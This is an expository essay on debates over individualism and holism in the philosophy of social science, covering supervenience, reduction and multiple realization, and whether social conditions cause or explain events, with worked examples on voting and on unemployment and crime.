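The simplest response is to allow material facts into the base and still call the result individualism. Guala calls this "extended individualism", a label he credits to the philosopher Frank Hindriks. Individualists originally wanted to get rid of things like collective minds, not objects like cellos. Guala has some sympathy with the response, but he points out that several individualists defined their view more narrowly. In 1991, for example, Little described social entities as "nothing but ensembles of individuals" in various relations. Extended individualism concedes that facts about people do not fix the social facts by themselves. It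 also needs a way to decide which material facts to include, and the storm example shows how hard it is to find one that does not lead to physicalism.

In *Minding the gap between micro and macro*, Müller Fonseca (2022) argues for adding institutions to the base. He develops an earlier reply by Péter Galbács, who argued that the base must include the institutional setting in which people act. The government owes more after a hurricane only because its own rules provide for it. On Müller Fonseca's account, the base consists of people's circumstances together with the rules. The storm affects this base, which determines how much the government owes. He defends the same view in the article *Ontological wars in economics* (2024).

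He is right that no storm would create a debt without the policy. But the policy, the people and the damage are the same in both cases, so adding the policy to the base leaves the two bases alike while the debts still differ. Epstein had already noted that his counterexamples still work if the base includes institutions. To make the bases differ, Müller Fonseca would have to add either the storm's category or the fact that the higher rate applies. The category is a fact about the weather, and adding it would begin to turn individualism into physicalism. The fact that the higher rate applies is hardly different from the debt itself, so adding it would be circular.

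Even if the reply worked, it would support a claim about microeconomics and macroeconomics rather than ontological individualism, because a compensation policy is a social fact. An individualist would still have to show that facts about individuals determine the policy. Epstein discusses a related but separate thesis, "anchor individualism", on which facts about individuals set the conditions for something to have a social property. For example, legislators' actions and beliefs might set both rates of compensation, while the weather determines which rate applies.

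### Narrowing the social facts

Guala would rather have individualists cover fewer social facts. He thinks they are committed only to a claim about *projectible* properties, the ones that support predictions and explanations. Steel and aluminium corkscrews open bottles equally well because both metals are rigid. Similarly, economists can say that people buy less of a good when its price rises, without knowing what the good is made of. He thinks Currie and later philosophers made individualism too easy to attack by applying it to every social fact, including the fact that Smith voted.

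Guala applies this to another of Epstein's examples. A power spike breaks the refrigerators at several Starbucks outlets, and the milk spoils. The company is already struggling and underinsured, so it becomes insolvent while its owners and employees are asleep. He replies that no economic theory is likely to mention the power spike. It merely triggers a change in revenues and costs, which economists use to explain what happens next. The company's capacity to generate value is what matters, and standard economic theory treats value as an individualistic property. He makes a similar point about technology, which one leading dictionary of economics identifies with a kind of knowledge.

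This reply has some force against the cellist example, since there may be no interesting generalization about cellists that depends on what cellos are made of. It is less convincing about the storm, because government debt does appear in economists' generalizations and so is presumably projectible. Guala could call the storm a mere trigger too, but the debt would still differ between two cases in which the facts about individuals were the same. He says that a social property threatens individualism only if it is projectible *because* something material realizes it. One could accept this claim about where social properties get their explanatory power and also accept all of Epstein's counterexamples to supervenience.

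Guala therefore gives up Currie's claim that the totality of individual facts determines the totality of social facts. He does not try to prove that individualism is true, and he accepts that a future social science might need material properties, though he doubts that any social science needs them yet. Actor-network theory, a sociological approach that treats microbes and railways as members of the same networks as people, is a possible example, but its proponents say that they are not looking for causal generalizations. Guala's defence also assumes that scientific explanations rely on general causal theories, and he acknowledges that critics may reject this.

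Little, writing on Understanding Society, accepts more of Epstein's argument but thinks it matters less. He finds it convincing on its own terms, but says that sociologists who explain social outcomes through individuals' actions can carry on as before if they stop describing their approach in terms of supervenience. Epstein thinks the argument matters more for economists. A model that included only individuals and their immediate surroundings would show no difference between the two storms until year 4, when it could explain the extra taxes by what people had just learned. It might get every payment right and still give the wrong figure for the government's debt in the first three years.

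## If individuals fix the social facts, can social science be reduced to claims about individuals?

Even if facts about individuals fix all the social facts, social scientists may not be able to derive what they know about banks, churches and parliaments from a theory that mentions only individuals. Harold Kincaid argues that in general they could not. In *Why the social sciences are irreducible*, Hansson Wahlberg (2017) says this now appears to be the orthodox view. Philosophers who hold it disagree about why reduction fails, and the reason they give most often, multiple realization, is weaker than it looks.

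### What a reduction requires

A reduction, in this debate, is a relation between two theories. The usual account comes from the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who published it in 1961. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, Nagel held that one theory reduces to another when its laws follow from the other theory's laws with the help of bridge laws, which connect the two vocabularies. A theory of individuals would need bridge laws because it doesn't contain words like "bureaucracy". Such a law might have this form:

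*x* is a bureaucracy if and only if *x* is *P*

Here *P* stands for a description that mentions only individuals and their relations. Paull and Sider proved that such a description exists if global supervenience holds. But it may be an endless list, and much of the dispute is about whether such a list could serve in a reduction.

Participants in this debate also mean different things when they say that one "can" reduce a theory. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, takes reductionists to mean what a completed science could do in principle. Kincaid (2014), in *Dead Ends and Live Issues in the Individualism-Holism Debate*, thinks that a claim about what God could do has little relevance to social science. He considers the more practical claim that researchers can, now or soon, derive every well-confirmed social generalization at least approximately from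 accounts of individuals and their relations. Evidence against the practical claim may not count against the claim about a completed science.

### Kincaid's obstacles

Kincaid (1986), in *Reduction, Explanation, and Individualism*, accepts that individuals make up social wholes and that facts about individuals determine the facts about those wholes. Individuals, he writes, "exhaust the social world". But he denies that reduction follows, because he thinks social terms resist it for much the same reasons that mental terms resist reduction to physical ones.

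One of these reasons is multiple realization. Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1967 that octopuses and mammals both feel pain although their brains are very different, so a single kind of physical state is unlikely to accompany pain in every creature. Kincaid makes the same point about social kinds such as peer groups and bureaucracies. One peer group might be four schoolchildren who eat lunch together, and another might be surgeons in different cities who judge each other's work. A bridge law for "peer group" would then need a long list of arrangements joined by "or". Jerry Fodor, who developed Putnam's argument in 1974, called this kind of list a "wild disjunction".

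Context poses a different difficulty. In Currie's example, a raised arm is a vote only in the right setting, so a description of what one person does may leave out what makes it a social act. Kincaid's 2014 chapter gives a biological parallel. Biologists can explain in molecular terms how antibodies work, but antibodies have very diverse chemical structures. A molecule is an antibody because it activates the immune system, so a description of the molecule alone leaves out what makes it one.

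Descriptions of individuals may also presuppose the social facts they are supposed to replace, as Lukes argued with soldiers and armies. Kincaid wrote in a 1996 book that "there are no prisoners without prisons", so explaining a riot by what the prisoners wanted does not remove the prison from the explanation. Julie Zahle objected in 2007 that arguments of this kind beg the question against the individualist. Kincaid has since conceded that the argument overreaches as an all-purpose defence of holism, and says he only "flirted" with it. He now thinks that some roles presuppose more of the social world than others, and that one has to check how much each proposed explanation presupposes. He allows that some quite specific social accounts might reduce to individualist ones, and that such reductions could be valuable.

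Kincaid also rejects the inference that Van Bouwel calls the ontological fallacy, because what we can explain depends on our concepts as well as on what things are made of. He pointed out in 2014 that quantum mechanics explained the structure of only the simplest molecules. Chemists still needed ideas such as valence and bonding for complex ones, even though every molecule consists of particles. He grants that some of these failures reflect the limits of our knowledge, but adds that reductionists claim our knowledge is sufficient. That is a fair reply to someone who expects to carry out the reduction soon, but it does not address the claim that a completed science could do so.

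Bradie (2016), in *Individualism and Holism in the Social Sciences*, identifies two main claims in Kincaid's book on the unity of science. The first is that the sciences have a unity that does not depend on reduction, and the second is that the dispute between individualists and holists is empirical rather than conceptual. If Kincaid is right about the second, no general argument from multiple realization, including his own, could settle the dispute.

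### A majority among 101 voters

Multiple realization shows less than it may seem to, because a short description can sometimes replace a long list of realizations. In the club of five, "Ann has at least three votes" could replace a list of 16 patterns, and an equally short description can replace a far longer list. Suppose that 101 people each vote for A or B. "At least 51 people voted for A" covers every pattern in which A has a majority. A has a majority in exactly half of the 2¹⁰¹ possible patterns, because no tie is possible and reversing every vote turns a majority for A into a majority for B. "A majority for A" therefore has 2¹⁰⁰ realizations, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰. A computer that listed a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years to finish.

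Yet the bridge law fits on one line. Let *v*₁ be 1 if the first voter chooses A and 0 if she chooses B, and so on for the others. Then:

A has a majority if and only if *v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*₁₀₁ ≥ 51

We can also use this bridge law to derive a social regularity. Suppose the same people always vote in two rounds, and a political scientist notices that whenever A wins a majority in the first round, it also wins one in the second. Suppose a psychologist also finds that nobody who votes for A in the first round switches to B. Then each *v* is at least as large in the second round as in the first, so their sum cannot fall, and if it was at least 51 it still is. This derives the political scientist's regularity from the psychologist's in the way Nagel required, and the same derivation covers all 2¹⁰⁰ patterns.

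Many different realizations block reduction only if they have nothing in common that a theory of individuals can state. The patterns in which A wins do have something in common, since they all contain at least 51 votes for A. Kincaid has to claim that no similar description covers every peer group or every bureaucracy. He may well be right, but counting the different arrangements doesn't show it. The evidence would have to come from attempts to find such a description and the reasons they fail.

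The example is also easier than most because it takes votes for granted. People can vote by marking a piece of paper, raising a hand or pressing a button, and these acts have little in common apart from their role in the election. So the problems of context and presupposition arise again when we ask what makes something a vote. An individualist can again cite the members' acceptance of a rule about what counts as one. Baumann (2024), in *The Social and the Individual*, sees no problem with citing attitudes that have social content, as this one does. He says a reduction isn't meant to eliminate talk about social things, just as a naturalistic account of religion can keep the religious vocabulary. His reply works better for beliefs than for roles, since nobody can be a prisoner in a prison that doesn't exist.

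### Can a law contain a list?

Fodor's version of the argument would count against reduction even if someone could write out the complete list of realizations. Suppose that a social law connects two properties, *P* and *Q*, and that each has several realizations at the level of individuals. Sober sets out how a reductionist could derive the law:

1. If *A*₁ then *B*₁, if *A*₂ then *B*₂, and so on up to *Aₙ* and *Bₙ*.
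2. So if *A*₁ or *A*₂ or … or *Aₙ*, then *B*₁ or *B*₂ or … or *Bₙ*.
3. Something is *P* if and only if it is *A*₁ or *A*₂ or … or *Aₙ*.
4. Something is *Q* if and only if it is *B*₁ or *B*₂ or … or *Bₙ*.
5. Therefore, if *P* then *Q*.

Fodor does not deny that the conclusion follows, but he thinks the derivation fails to explain why the conclusion is a law. On his view, a law has to connect natural kinds, and a list of dissimilar kinds joined by "or" is not itself a kind, so the statements in lines 2, 3 and 4 are not laws.

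Sober finds this hard to accept. At a certain pressure, water boils whenever its temperature exceeds 100°C, and this is still a law if we write it as a list of temperatures (101°C, 102°C and so on). He admits that water boils by the same process at all these temperatures, while the realizations of *P* may work in quite different ways, but he doesn't see why that should prevent a law from containing a list. Antireductionists sometimes add that nobody could complete the list of realizations, which Sober points out is a separate objection. If they mean only that we do not yet know all the realizations, their objection doesn't bear on what is possible in principle.

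Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, is more sympathetic to Fodor's premise but draws a conclusion from it that Fodor would not want. His main example is jade, which turned out to be two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose we have looked at millions of pieces of jade and they were all green, but we then discover that they were all jadeite. We would no longer have good evidence that jade in general is green, because we would have learned nothing about nephrite. Describing a kind with an "or" does not by itself block this sort of inference. Every emerald is either African or non-African, yet green emeralds from Africa do give us reason to expect green ones elsewhere. The inference works for emeralds because they resemble each other in the relevant way, which jadeite and nephrite do not.

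Kim then asks why pain should be any different from jade. If the states that realize pain in humans, reptiles and Martians are too different for their disjunction to appear in a law, then pain, which always occurs together with that disjunction, should be unfit to appear in one too. There would then be separate theories of human pain and reptilian pain, each tied to a particular kind of nervous system, but no general science of pain.

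Kim's argument is about minds, but it raises the same problem for holists about society. Suppose that tax offices and religious orders are both bureaucracies, and researchers have found that tax offices resist reform. If the two are as different as jadeite and nephrite, this finding is no evidence about religious orders, and there may be no general law about bureaucracies to reduce. If it is evidence about them, the list that includes both looks more like the emeralds, and Fodor's reason for excluding it from a bridge law no longer applies. Either way, it is hard to use multiple realization to defend social laws that hold generally but do not reduce.

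A holist could challenge Kim's assumption that higher-level regularities hold because of regularities among their realizers. Firms with very different internal arrangements might all cut costs when demand falls, because competition bankrupts the ones that don't. Evidence about one kind of firm would then apply to another, even though they had little in common internally. But this reply depends on facts about competition, so the holist would need evidence from actual markets.

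Other defenders of reductionism give up the demand for one bridge law that covers every case, and reduce human pain and reptilian pain separately. Sober thinks this answers only part of the question. If psychologists have explanations that cite pain in general, reducing each kind of pain separately does not reduce those explanations. Similarly, someone might reduce a theory of tax offices and a theory of religious orders and still leave a theory of bureaucracies unreduced.

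### Explaining without reducing

Even if social laws cannot be derived from laws about individuals, an individualist might still be able to explain every social event in terms of individuals. Kincaid therefore treated explanation separately in 1986. He rejected both the claim that an adequate theory must refer only to individuals and the weaker claim that a theory of individuals is enough to explain social phenomena fully. He argued that the weaker claim does not follow from supervenience. He did defend one individualist restriction on explanation as far more plausible and significant than one would at first suspect.

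Raimo Tuomela (1990) challenged the second of these rejections in a critical note, *Methodological Individualism and Explanation*. He took Kincaid's main reason to be that a theory of individuals cannot adequately explain social kinds. Tuomela replied that an individualist can reinterpret talk about those kinds, and that the reinterpretation will sometimes contain a direct counterpart of the holist's social kind but need not. For example, instead of citing a teenager's peer group, an individualist might cite her beliefs about what certain other people expect of her.

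Replying in the same issue, Kincaid (1990), in *Eliminativism and Methodological Individualism*, argued that the reductions Tuomela and others had proposed either presuppose social terms or run into multiple realization. In the case of the teenager, the individualist has to say which other people matter. If he says "the members of her peer group", he has used the term he meant to replace. If he lists the people and their relations to her, he will need a different list for the surgeons. Kincaid also took Tuomela to favour eliminativism, which here means doing without social kinds. He called this position nearly self-refuting, and said that defending it would take a detailed empirical critique of the social sciences, which Tuomela had not provided.

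The exchange leaves open how much a description of individuals explains when it does not amount to a reduction. Putnam had given a severe answer with the example of a cubical peg, 15/16 of an inch on each side, that passes through a one-inch square hole but not through a round hole one inch across. He thought the shapes and sizes explain this, and that a description of all the molecules would be a terrible explanation or none at all. Kincaid (1988), in *Supervenience and explanation*, disagreed. He held that lower-level theories do explain, but may leave important questions unanswered about laws and about what would have happened in other circumstances. For example, a complete record of withdrawals may explain why a bank ran out of cash on Tuesday without showing whether deposit insurance would have saved it.

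Sober also thinks that Putnam was too severe. A general explanation has breadth and a detailed one has depth, and he regards the choice between them as a matter of taste. In some cases the detail even changes the probabilities. If a condition *P* has two possible realizations, *A*₁ and *A*₂, then the probability of an outcome *Q* given *P* is a weighted average:

Pr(*Q* | *P*) = Pr(*Q* | *A*₁) × Pr(*A*₁ | *P*) + Pr(*Q* | *A*₂) × Pr(*A*₂ | *P*)

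In Sober's own example, two carcinogens in cigarette smoke might cause cancer at different rates. Banks could differ in the same way. Suppose that half of the banks that lose the public's confidence do so because a few large depositors are worried, and 30 per cent of these fail within a month. In the other half, thousands of small depositors are worried, and 10 per cent fail. Under the general law, every bank that has lost the public's confidence then has a 20 per cent chance of failing (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10). A regulator who knows which depositors are worried can predict failure more accurately, but someone who wants to know how dangerous losing the public's confidence is in general needs the average.

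The philosopher Masako Ohta (1999), in *付随性と説明の十分性について* ("On supervenience and the sufficiency of explanation"), argues against Kincaid that whether an explanation is complete often depends on the interests of the person asking for it. If so, one cannot say whether individualist theory fully explains a bank failure without specifying what someone wants to know about it. That weakens Kincaid's general verdict that lower-level explanations are incomplete, but he can still point to particular questions that a given description of individuals does not answer.

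In later work, Kincaid mainly criticises the claim that individualist explanations are always better. Zahle and Kincaid (2019), in *Why be a methodological individualist?*, consider arguments for individualism from causation, explanatory depth, agency and normativity, and find none convincing. They accept that individualist explanations may sometimes be better, but see no reason to think they always must be.

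### Is a team the same thing as its members?

Hansson Wahlberg agrees that social science is irreducible, but thinks multiple realization is irrelevant. His standard for reduction is stricter than Nagel's. Nagel allowed bridge laws that merely correlate two things, but Hansson Wahlberg follows later philosophers in requiring that the two things be identical, because a correlation leaves us with two sets of things in the world and does not explain why they are correlated.

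He requires identities of two kinds. In a *type* identity, the property of being a team would be the same as some property a theory of individuals can describe. In a *token* identity, a particular team would be the same thing as certain particular people. Holists who rely on multiple realization deny the type identities but usually accept the token ones. Kincaid, for example, wrote in 2009 that any particular social entity at a given time is identical with the sum of the individuals composing it.

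Hansson Wahlberg argues that these token identities are false. They face some of the same difficulties as the view that a group just is its members. For example, a team can change its players. He adds that the players existed before anyone formed the team, so if the team were identical with the players, it would have existed before its own formation.

An individualist could try to avoid these problems by identifying the team with a sum of its players' *temporal parts*, namely the stretches of their lives when they belong to the team. This sum begins when the team does and can include different players at different times. But distinct groups can have the same members throughout their existence. Hansson Wahlberg borrows an example from the philosopher Gabriel Uzquiano, who imagines a club whose members are always exactly the justices then serving on the US Supreme Court. The club and the court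 would involve the same stretches of the same lives, so this proposal would wrongly count them as one group.

As a last resort, the individualist can say that a group also includes the relations between its members, such as their rights and obligations. The justices have different obligations as members of the court and as members of the club, so the two groups would be distinct after all. Hansson Wahlberg replies that obligations are obscure and abstract, and he doubts that individualists would want to treat them as literal parts of a group, since they were trying to make groups less mysterious. This is the weakest step in his argument, because it shows that the proposal is unattractive rather than impossible.

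If he is right about the token identities, the usual argument for holism fails along with the reduction. That argument assumes that different collections of people can each have the property of being a team. On his view, only the team has this property, and the team is distinct from the collection of people who make it up. He claims to have proved only that teams of the sort social scientists describe, if they exist, are not identical with their members.

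How much this matters depends on whether one accepts his standard for reduction. In the election, one can derive the second-round majority from the votes without deciding whether the electorate is identical with the 101 voters. Reduction in Nagel's original sense therefore does not require token identities, and Hansson Wahlberg himself allows bridge laws that link a team to people who stand in certain relations without identifying the two. Baumann defends a form of reduction without identity. He says that a group discussion is *constituted* solely by the participants' contributions, meaning that a description of these contributions, together with the relevant definitions and background assumptions, entails a description of the discussion. Nothing constitutes itself, so the discussion is not identical with the contributions. Baumann calls this view reductive individualism and combines it with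 holism about explanation.

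## Can social conditions explain or cause what happens, over and above what individuals do?

People often say that unemployment causes crime, or that a loss of public confidence brought down a bank. If ontological individualism is true, there is also an account of each case in terms of what particular people wanted and did. That account may seem to leave nothing for the unemployment or the loss of confidence to cause.

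Christian List and Kai Spiekermann argue in *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science* (2013) that some social conditions are causes, and that this is compatible with facts about individuals fixing all the social facts. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit had earlier defended the more cautious position that individuals do all the causing, but social conditions still explain something that a list of individual causes leaves out.

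### Four individualist theses

List and Spiekermann separate four things that an individualist might believe:

- *About facts*: facts about individuals fix all the social facts. This is ontological individualism, stated as a supervenience claim.
- *About particular objects*: each particular team, strike or election is the same thing as some particular arrangement of individuals.
- *About properties*: each social property, such as being a strike, is the same property as one that a theory of individuals could describe.
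- *About causal explanations*: individual-level properties are enough for every causal explanation of a social event.

The thesis about properties is the most demanding. If being a strike is itself an individual-level property, then two worlds with the same pattern of individual-level properties must contain the same strikes, so the thesis about facts follows. The thesis about causal explanations also follows, because citing a strike as a cause is already citing an individual-level property. The thesis about particular objects follows too, at least for events, if an event is just something's having a property at a time.

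Much less follows in the other direction. Because of multiple realization, someone can accept the thesis about facts and deny the one about properties. The example of two committees with the same five members shows that they can also deny the thesis about particular objects. The thesis about particular objects does not even imply the thesis about facts. A raised arm may be the same event as a vote, but what makes it a vote might include something besides individuals.

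List and Spiekermann accept the thesis about facts but deny that the thesis about causal explanations holds in general. The exclusion argument, which Kim developed for minds and brains, is meant to show that these two positions are inconsistent.

### The exclusion argument

Applied to a bank that fails after the public loses confidence in it, the argument runs as follows:

1. On this occasion, what several thousand customers believed and did realized the public's loss of confidence.
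2. This realization was enough to bring about the bank's failure, and so caused it.
3. The loss of confidence is not identical with its realization, because different customers with different beliefs could also have realized it.
4. If one thing is enough to cause an event, nothing distinct from it also causes the event, unless the event has two independent causes, like the death of a man whom two assassins shoot at the same moment.
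5. The loss of confidence and its realization are not independent in the way the two assassins are.
6. So the loss of confidence did not cause the failure.

If the argument works, social conditions are *epiphenomenal*, meaning that they have causes but no effects. But individualists should hesitate before using it. Beliefs and desires are plausibly related to brain states as social conditions are related to individuals, so a parallel argument would show that fear never causes a bank's customers to withdraw their savings. Anyone who wants to explain bank runs by what people believe therefore has as much reason as a holist to look for the faulty step.

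### Causes as difference-makers

List and Spiekermann reject step 2. In their view, being enough to produce an effect does not make something its cause, because a cause also has to make a difference to the effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on holism sets out their test. A property C causes a property E when E tracks C in two ways, other things being equal:

- if C were present, E would be present too;
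- if C were absent, E would be absent too.

The exact realization of the loss of confidence meets the condition about presence, because the bank would have failed if exactly those customers had believed and done exactly those things. But it does not meet the condition about absence. If one customer had stayed at home that morning and her neighbour had gone to the bank instead, that exact realization would have been absent, but the public would still have lost confidence and the bank would still have failed. The loss of confidence itself meets both conditions, as long as the bank would have survived if the public had continued to trust it. So the loss of confidence, rather than its exact realization, caused the failure.

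List and Spiekermann call a social condition of this kind *microrealization-robust*, meaning that it would have had the same effect if different individual-level properties had realized it. They think a good causal explanation has to cite the social condition in such cases and individuals in others. If the bank failed because a depositor who owned half the money in it took fright, an explanation that mentions only "the public" leaves out the person who made the difference. On this view, nobody can choose between individualist and holist explanations for all of social science at once, because the choice depends on how stable each causal relation is under changes in who does what.

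Their illustration is the United Nations climate summit in Copenhagen in December 2009, which ended without a binding treaty. They suggest it failed at least partly because there were so many parties and no common interest. Some countries could have sent other negotiators, and some negotiators could have been more patient or slept better, but there would still have been many parties who wanted different things. The relation between these conditions and the failure is therefore supposed to hold despite changes in the individuals.

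The case is plausible, but it is only an anecdote, and the condition about absence is hard to check. It requires that the summit would have succeeded with fewer parties or more common ground. Three large emitters meeting alone might also have failed to agree. Nobody can rerun the summit, so the evidence would have to come from comparing it with other negotiations.

Better evidence would not solve another problem. Suppose that candidate A beats candidate B by 80 votes to 21 among the 101 voters discussed earlier, and takes office. No single vote made a difference to the result, and neither did the exact pattern of votes, because A would still have won if one supporter had switched sides. A's majority did make a difference, so by List and Spiekermann's test it is the cause and the exact pattern is not. But "at least 51 people voted for A" describes the majority in terms of individuals, so an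 individualist who takes votes for granted can cite the same cause.

Robustness therefore counts against explanations that cite one *particular* arrangement of individuals, but not against every explanation in terms of individuals. The difference-making test does not settle whether a robust cause is irreducibly social, which is the earlier question about reduction.

The reply also depends on a particular view of causation. Some philosophers think that a cause must produce its effect through a process, as a ball breaks a window by striking it. On that view, the customers who emptied the bank are much better candidates for the cause than the public's state of confidence, however robust the connection. The encyclopedia notes that defences of social causes often depend heavily on the notion of causation they use.

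### Program explanation

Many philosophers and social scientists assume that a finer-grained explanation is better. *In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenism* (Jackson and Pettit 1992) quotes the political theorist Jon Elster, who considered a more detailed explanation "an end in itself", and Michael Taylor, who wanted a good explanation to be as fine-grained as possible. Jackson and Pettit reject this assumption without claiming that social conditions exert any causal force.

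Their idea takes its name from computers. When a computer runs a program that adds two numbers, the program ensures that some sequence of electronic events will produce the right sum. One can explain the answer on the screen by citing the program, although the electronic events, not the program, produced it. Similarly, a social condition *programs* for an effect if it makes it likely that some individual-level cause or other will produce it. Pettit also uses the example of a sealed flask that cracks when the water in it boils. Particular molecules break the glass, but at that temperature some molecules or other are almost certain to do so.

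Jackson and Pettit's social example is a rise in crime that follows a rise in unemployment. An individualist explanation names the people who lost their jobs, grew frustrated at having little money, and turned to crime. The holist explanation cites the rise in unemployment. From it we learn that if these people's motives had not changed, "the motivations of others would have done so". Jackson and Pettit say that the holist explanation gives *modally comparative* information, about what the actual world has in common with other ways things could have gone. The individualist explanation gives *modally contrastive* information, which distinguishes what actually happened from those alternatives.

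Some invented numbers show how this works. In a town of 1,000 workers, 100 lose their jobs. There are about 6.4 × 10¹³⁹ different groups of 100 that it could have been. Assume that nobody with a job steals, that each worker who loses a job has a 5 per cent chance of stealing something within the year, and that these people decide independently. Then the chance that at least one of them steals is:

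1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

Suppose a hundred people lose their jobs in a town that had no thefts, and that on average five people in such a group will steal. Any given one of them will probably not steal, but the town is almost certain to have some thefts. We could name the thieves without knowing that the town would almost certainly have had thefts even if a different hundred people had lost their jobs.

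Workers are not all alike, of course. Suppose now that 200 of the 1,000 are in debt and have a 10 per cent chance of stealing if they lose their jobs, while the other 800 have a 3.75 per cent chance. The average over all 1,000 is still 5 per cent. It now matters who loses a job, but how much it matters depends on what we want to explain:

| Who loses their jobs | Expected number of thieves | Chance of at least one thief |
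|---|---|---|
| 100 workers in debt | 10 | over 99.99% |
| 20 in debt, 80 not | 5 | 99.4% |
| 100 workers not in debt | 3.75 | 97.8% |

The rise in unemployment explains why the town has any theft at all, whoever loses a job. To explain why the town has ten thieves rather than four, we need to know that the layoffs fell on people in debt. If layoffs were random, who lost their jobs would seldom make much difference even to the number of thieves. About 95 per cent of the possible groups of 100 include between 13 and 27 workers in debt, which gives an expected number of thieves between 4.6 and 5.4. But firms do not lay people off at random, and a lender's former customers may all work at the factory that closes.

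### Causing an effect and programming for it

List and Spiekermann would say that the rise in unemployment caused the rise in crime in this town, because there would have been no thefts without the layoffs, and almost certainly some thefts whichever hundred workers had lost their jobs. On the program account, the thieves' motives were the causes, and unemployment was only causally relevant. Both accounts predict that the town will have less theft if fewer people lose their jobs, so a mayor deciding whether to subsidise the factory doesn't need to choose between them.

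The accounts differ over whether an explanation in terms of individuals can stand alongside the social one. On the difference-making account, the two compete. If it made no difference to whether crime rose exactly which workers lost their jobs, then the fact that those particular workers lost theirs did not cause the rise. Jackson and Pettit accept both explanations because each gives information that the other lacks, so they call their view ecumenical.

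Kim thought that program explanation accepts the conclusion of the exclusion argument, because it treats higher-level properties as informative but without causal power. For Jackson and Pettit, this need not be an objection. They set out to show that social conditions can be indispensable to explanation, and we often want explanations to include information about what would have happened anyway. But they do not claim that social conditions cause anything.

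It is also unclear how much robustness has to do with relevance. Suppose the queue at the town's job centre gets longer whenever workers lose their jobs. More thefts will follow a longer queue no matter who stands in it, but the queue does not explain the thefts. List and Spiekermann's test handles this case better than robustness alone, because moving benefit claims online would have shortened the queue without preventing any thefts. A condition can also be relevant without being robust. If the layoffs fall entirely on people in debt, the rise in unemployment is surely part of the reason there are ten thieves, even though laying off a different hundred workers would have led to about four.

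The philosopher Dave Elder-Vass defends social causes on different grounds. He argues that people have some powers only because of the relations that make them part of an organization. A manager can dismiss a hundred workers because of her position in the firm, and someone without that position could not dismiss them by saying the same words. Elder-Vass concludes that the layoffs cannot be explained only by abilities people have independently of such organizations, like talking and reading. His conclusion is persuasive, but an individualist may reply that the manager's position is a property of an individual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that individualists and holists often talk past each other because individualists classify roles and norms as features of individuals, while holists classify them as social.

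Elder-Vass, List and Spiekermann, and Jackson and Pettit all include ordinary people's motives in their explanations. None of them needs social forces that override what people decide, the possibility that Pettit's vertical individualism excludes.

*Macrostructural explanation in the social sciences* (2024) uses historical work in quantitative sociology to argue that neither the program view nor a rival view adequately describes how social structure explains. The rival view treats social structures as constraints, which explain what people do by forcing certain choices on them, making those choices more likely, or making them reasonable. Losing a job might be such a constraint, since it leaves a worker with fewer ways to pay the rent.

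### Which explanation is better?

Erik Weber and Jeroen Van Bouwel objected in 2002 that Jackson and Pettit had overlooked what people want explanations for. A detective investigating a burglary does not care that somebody else might have committed it if this burglar had kept his job, while a minister planning next year's budget has little use for the burglar's name. Each explanation contains the same information whoever is asking, but the value of that information depends on the person's purpose.

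Jackson and Pettit can accept most of this. They claim that the holist explanation contains information that the individualist one lacks, and this is true even if a detective has no use for that information. Still, the objection is a reason not to rank either kind of explanation above the other in general, since neither the finer explanation nor the more robust one is always better.

In a later article, *A pragmatist defense of non-relativistic explanatory pluralism in history and social science* (2008), Van Bouwel and Weber base their position on these purposes, which they call epistemic interests. *Explanatory pluralism* is the view that social science needs both individualist and holist explanations, and that the better one depends on the question. They point out that one can be a pluralist about questions, about answers, or about both. A historian who thinks it worth asking both why a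 revolution happened and why a certain man joined it is a pluralist about questions. If she also thinks one of these questions can have several good answers, she is also a pluralist about answers.

On this view, people's interests determine only which question is asked, so an explanation can be useful to someone without being good. For example, whether unemployment raised the crime rate does not depend on what the minister hopes to hear.

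Van Bouwel's standard example is the French Revolution. Following the sociologist Theda Skocpol, he asks why it broke out in 1789 and not in 1750. By 1789, the French state had spent heavily on the American War of Independence and faced growing economic competition from England, so it was much weaker than in 1750. Van Bouwel thinks this answers the question completely, and that describing how the state's weakness changed the beliefs of particular people, who then rebelled, would not improve the answer.

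An individualist could reply that we should not believe the explanation until we know how a shortage of money led anybody to revolt. This is a reasonable request for evidence, but a historian might meet it in other ways, for instance by comparing France with states that were equally short of money and had no revolution. Even if she does trace what individuals did, she may do so to support the explanation rather than to complete it.

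### Individualism as a rule for research

If methodological individualism rests on the idea that finer detail is always better, it is hard to see why researchers should stop at individuals. By the same reasoning, an explanation that cites people's nervous systems would be better still, and one that cites chemistry would be even better. Several philosophers, including Jackson and Pettit, have made this objection. Watkins's answer was that human dispositions are so familiar that they provide a natural stopping place. Van Bouwel reports that Ylikoski doubts all social explanations could stop at a single individual level, because what counts as the lower level depends on what one is trying to explain.

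Economists have offered a different reason for the rule. Gary Becker applied the same assumptions about individual choice to families, crime and addiction, and recommended them as the most promising basis for a unified social science. Uskali Mäki, a philosopher of economics who has also written on Jackson and Pettit's ecumenism, distinguishes two kinds of unification. A theory might let us derive descriptions of many phenomena from a few assumptions, or it might show that the same causes and mechanisms produce them all. If one model of rational choice fits both marriages and burglaries, that shows the model is versatile, but not that spouses and burglars decide in the same way. Becker once said that he seldom met decisive evidence against rationality, partly because rationality "can be pretty flexible", which is some reason to suspect that the unity comes from the model rather than from shared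 causes and mechanisms.

A milder version of the rule asks only for microfoundations, and Van Bouwel finds three forms of this demand:

- The sociologists Peter Hedström and Richard Swedberg hold that no social condition ever leads to another except through individuals, and that every explanation should mention individual action.
- Little wrote in 1994 that a social explanation is no explanation at all if the mechanisms at the level of individuals are entirely unknown.
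- By 2012, Little asked only that researchers have good reason to think that some such mechanism exists. They no longer have to include it in the explanation.

Little's later version fits the unemployment case well. A criminologist who says that layoffs raise crime should be able to sketch how they might, and her claim would be hard to defend if nobody who lost a job ever became short of money or frustrated. But she need not identify the five thieves. Kincaid would require even less of her, because we accept that a ball broke a window without knowing anything about how glass fractures.

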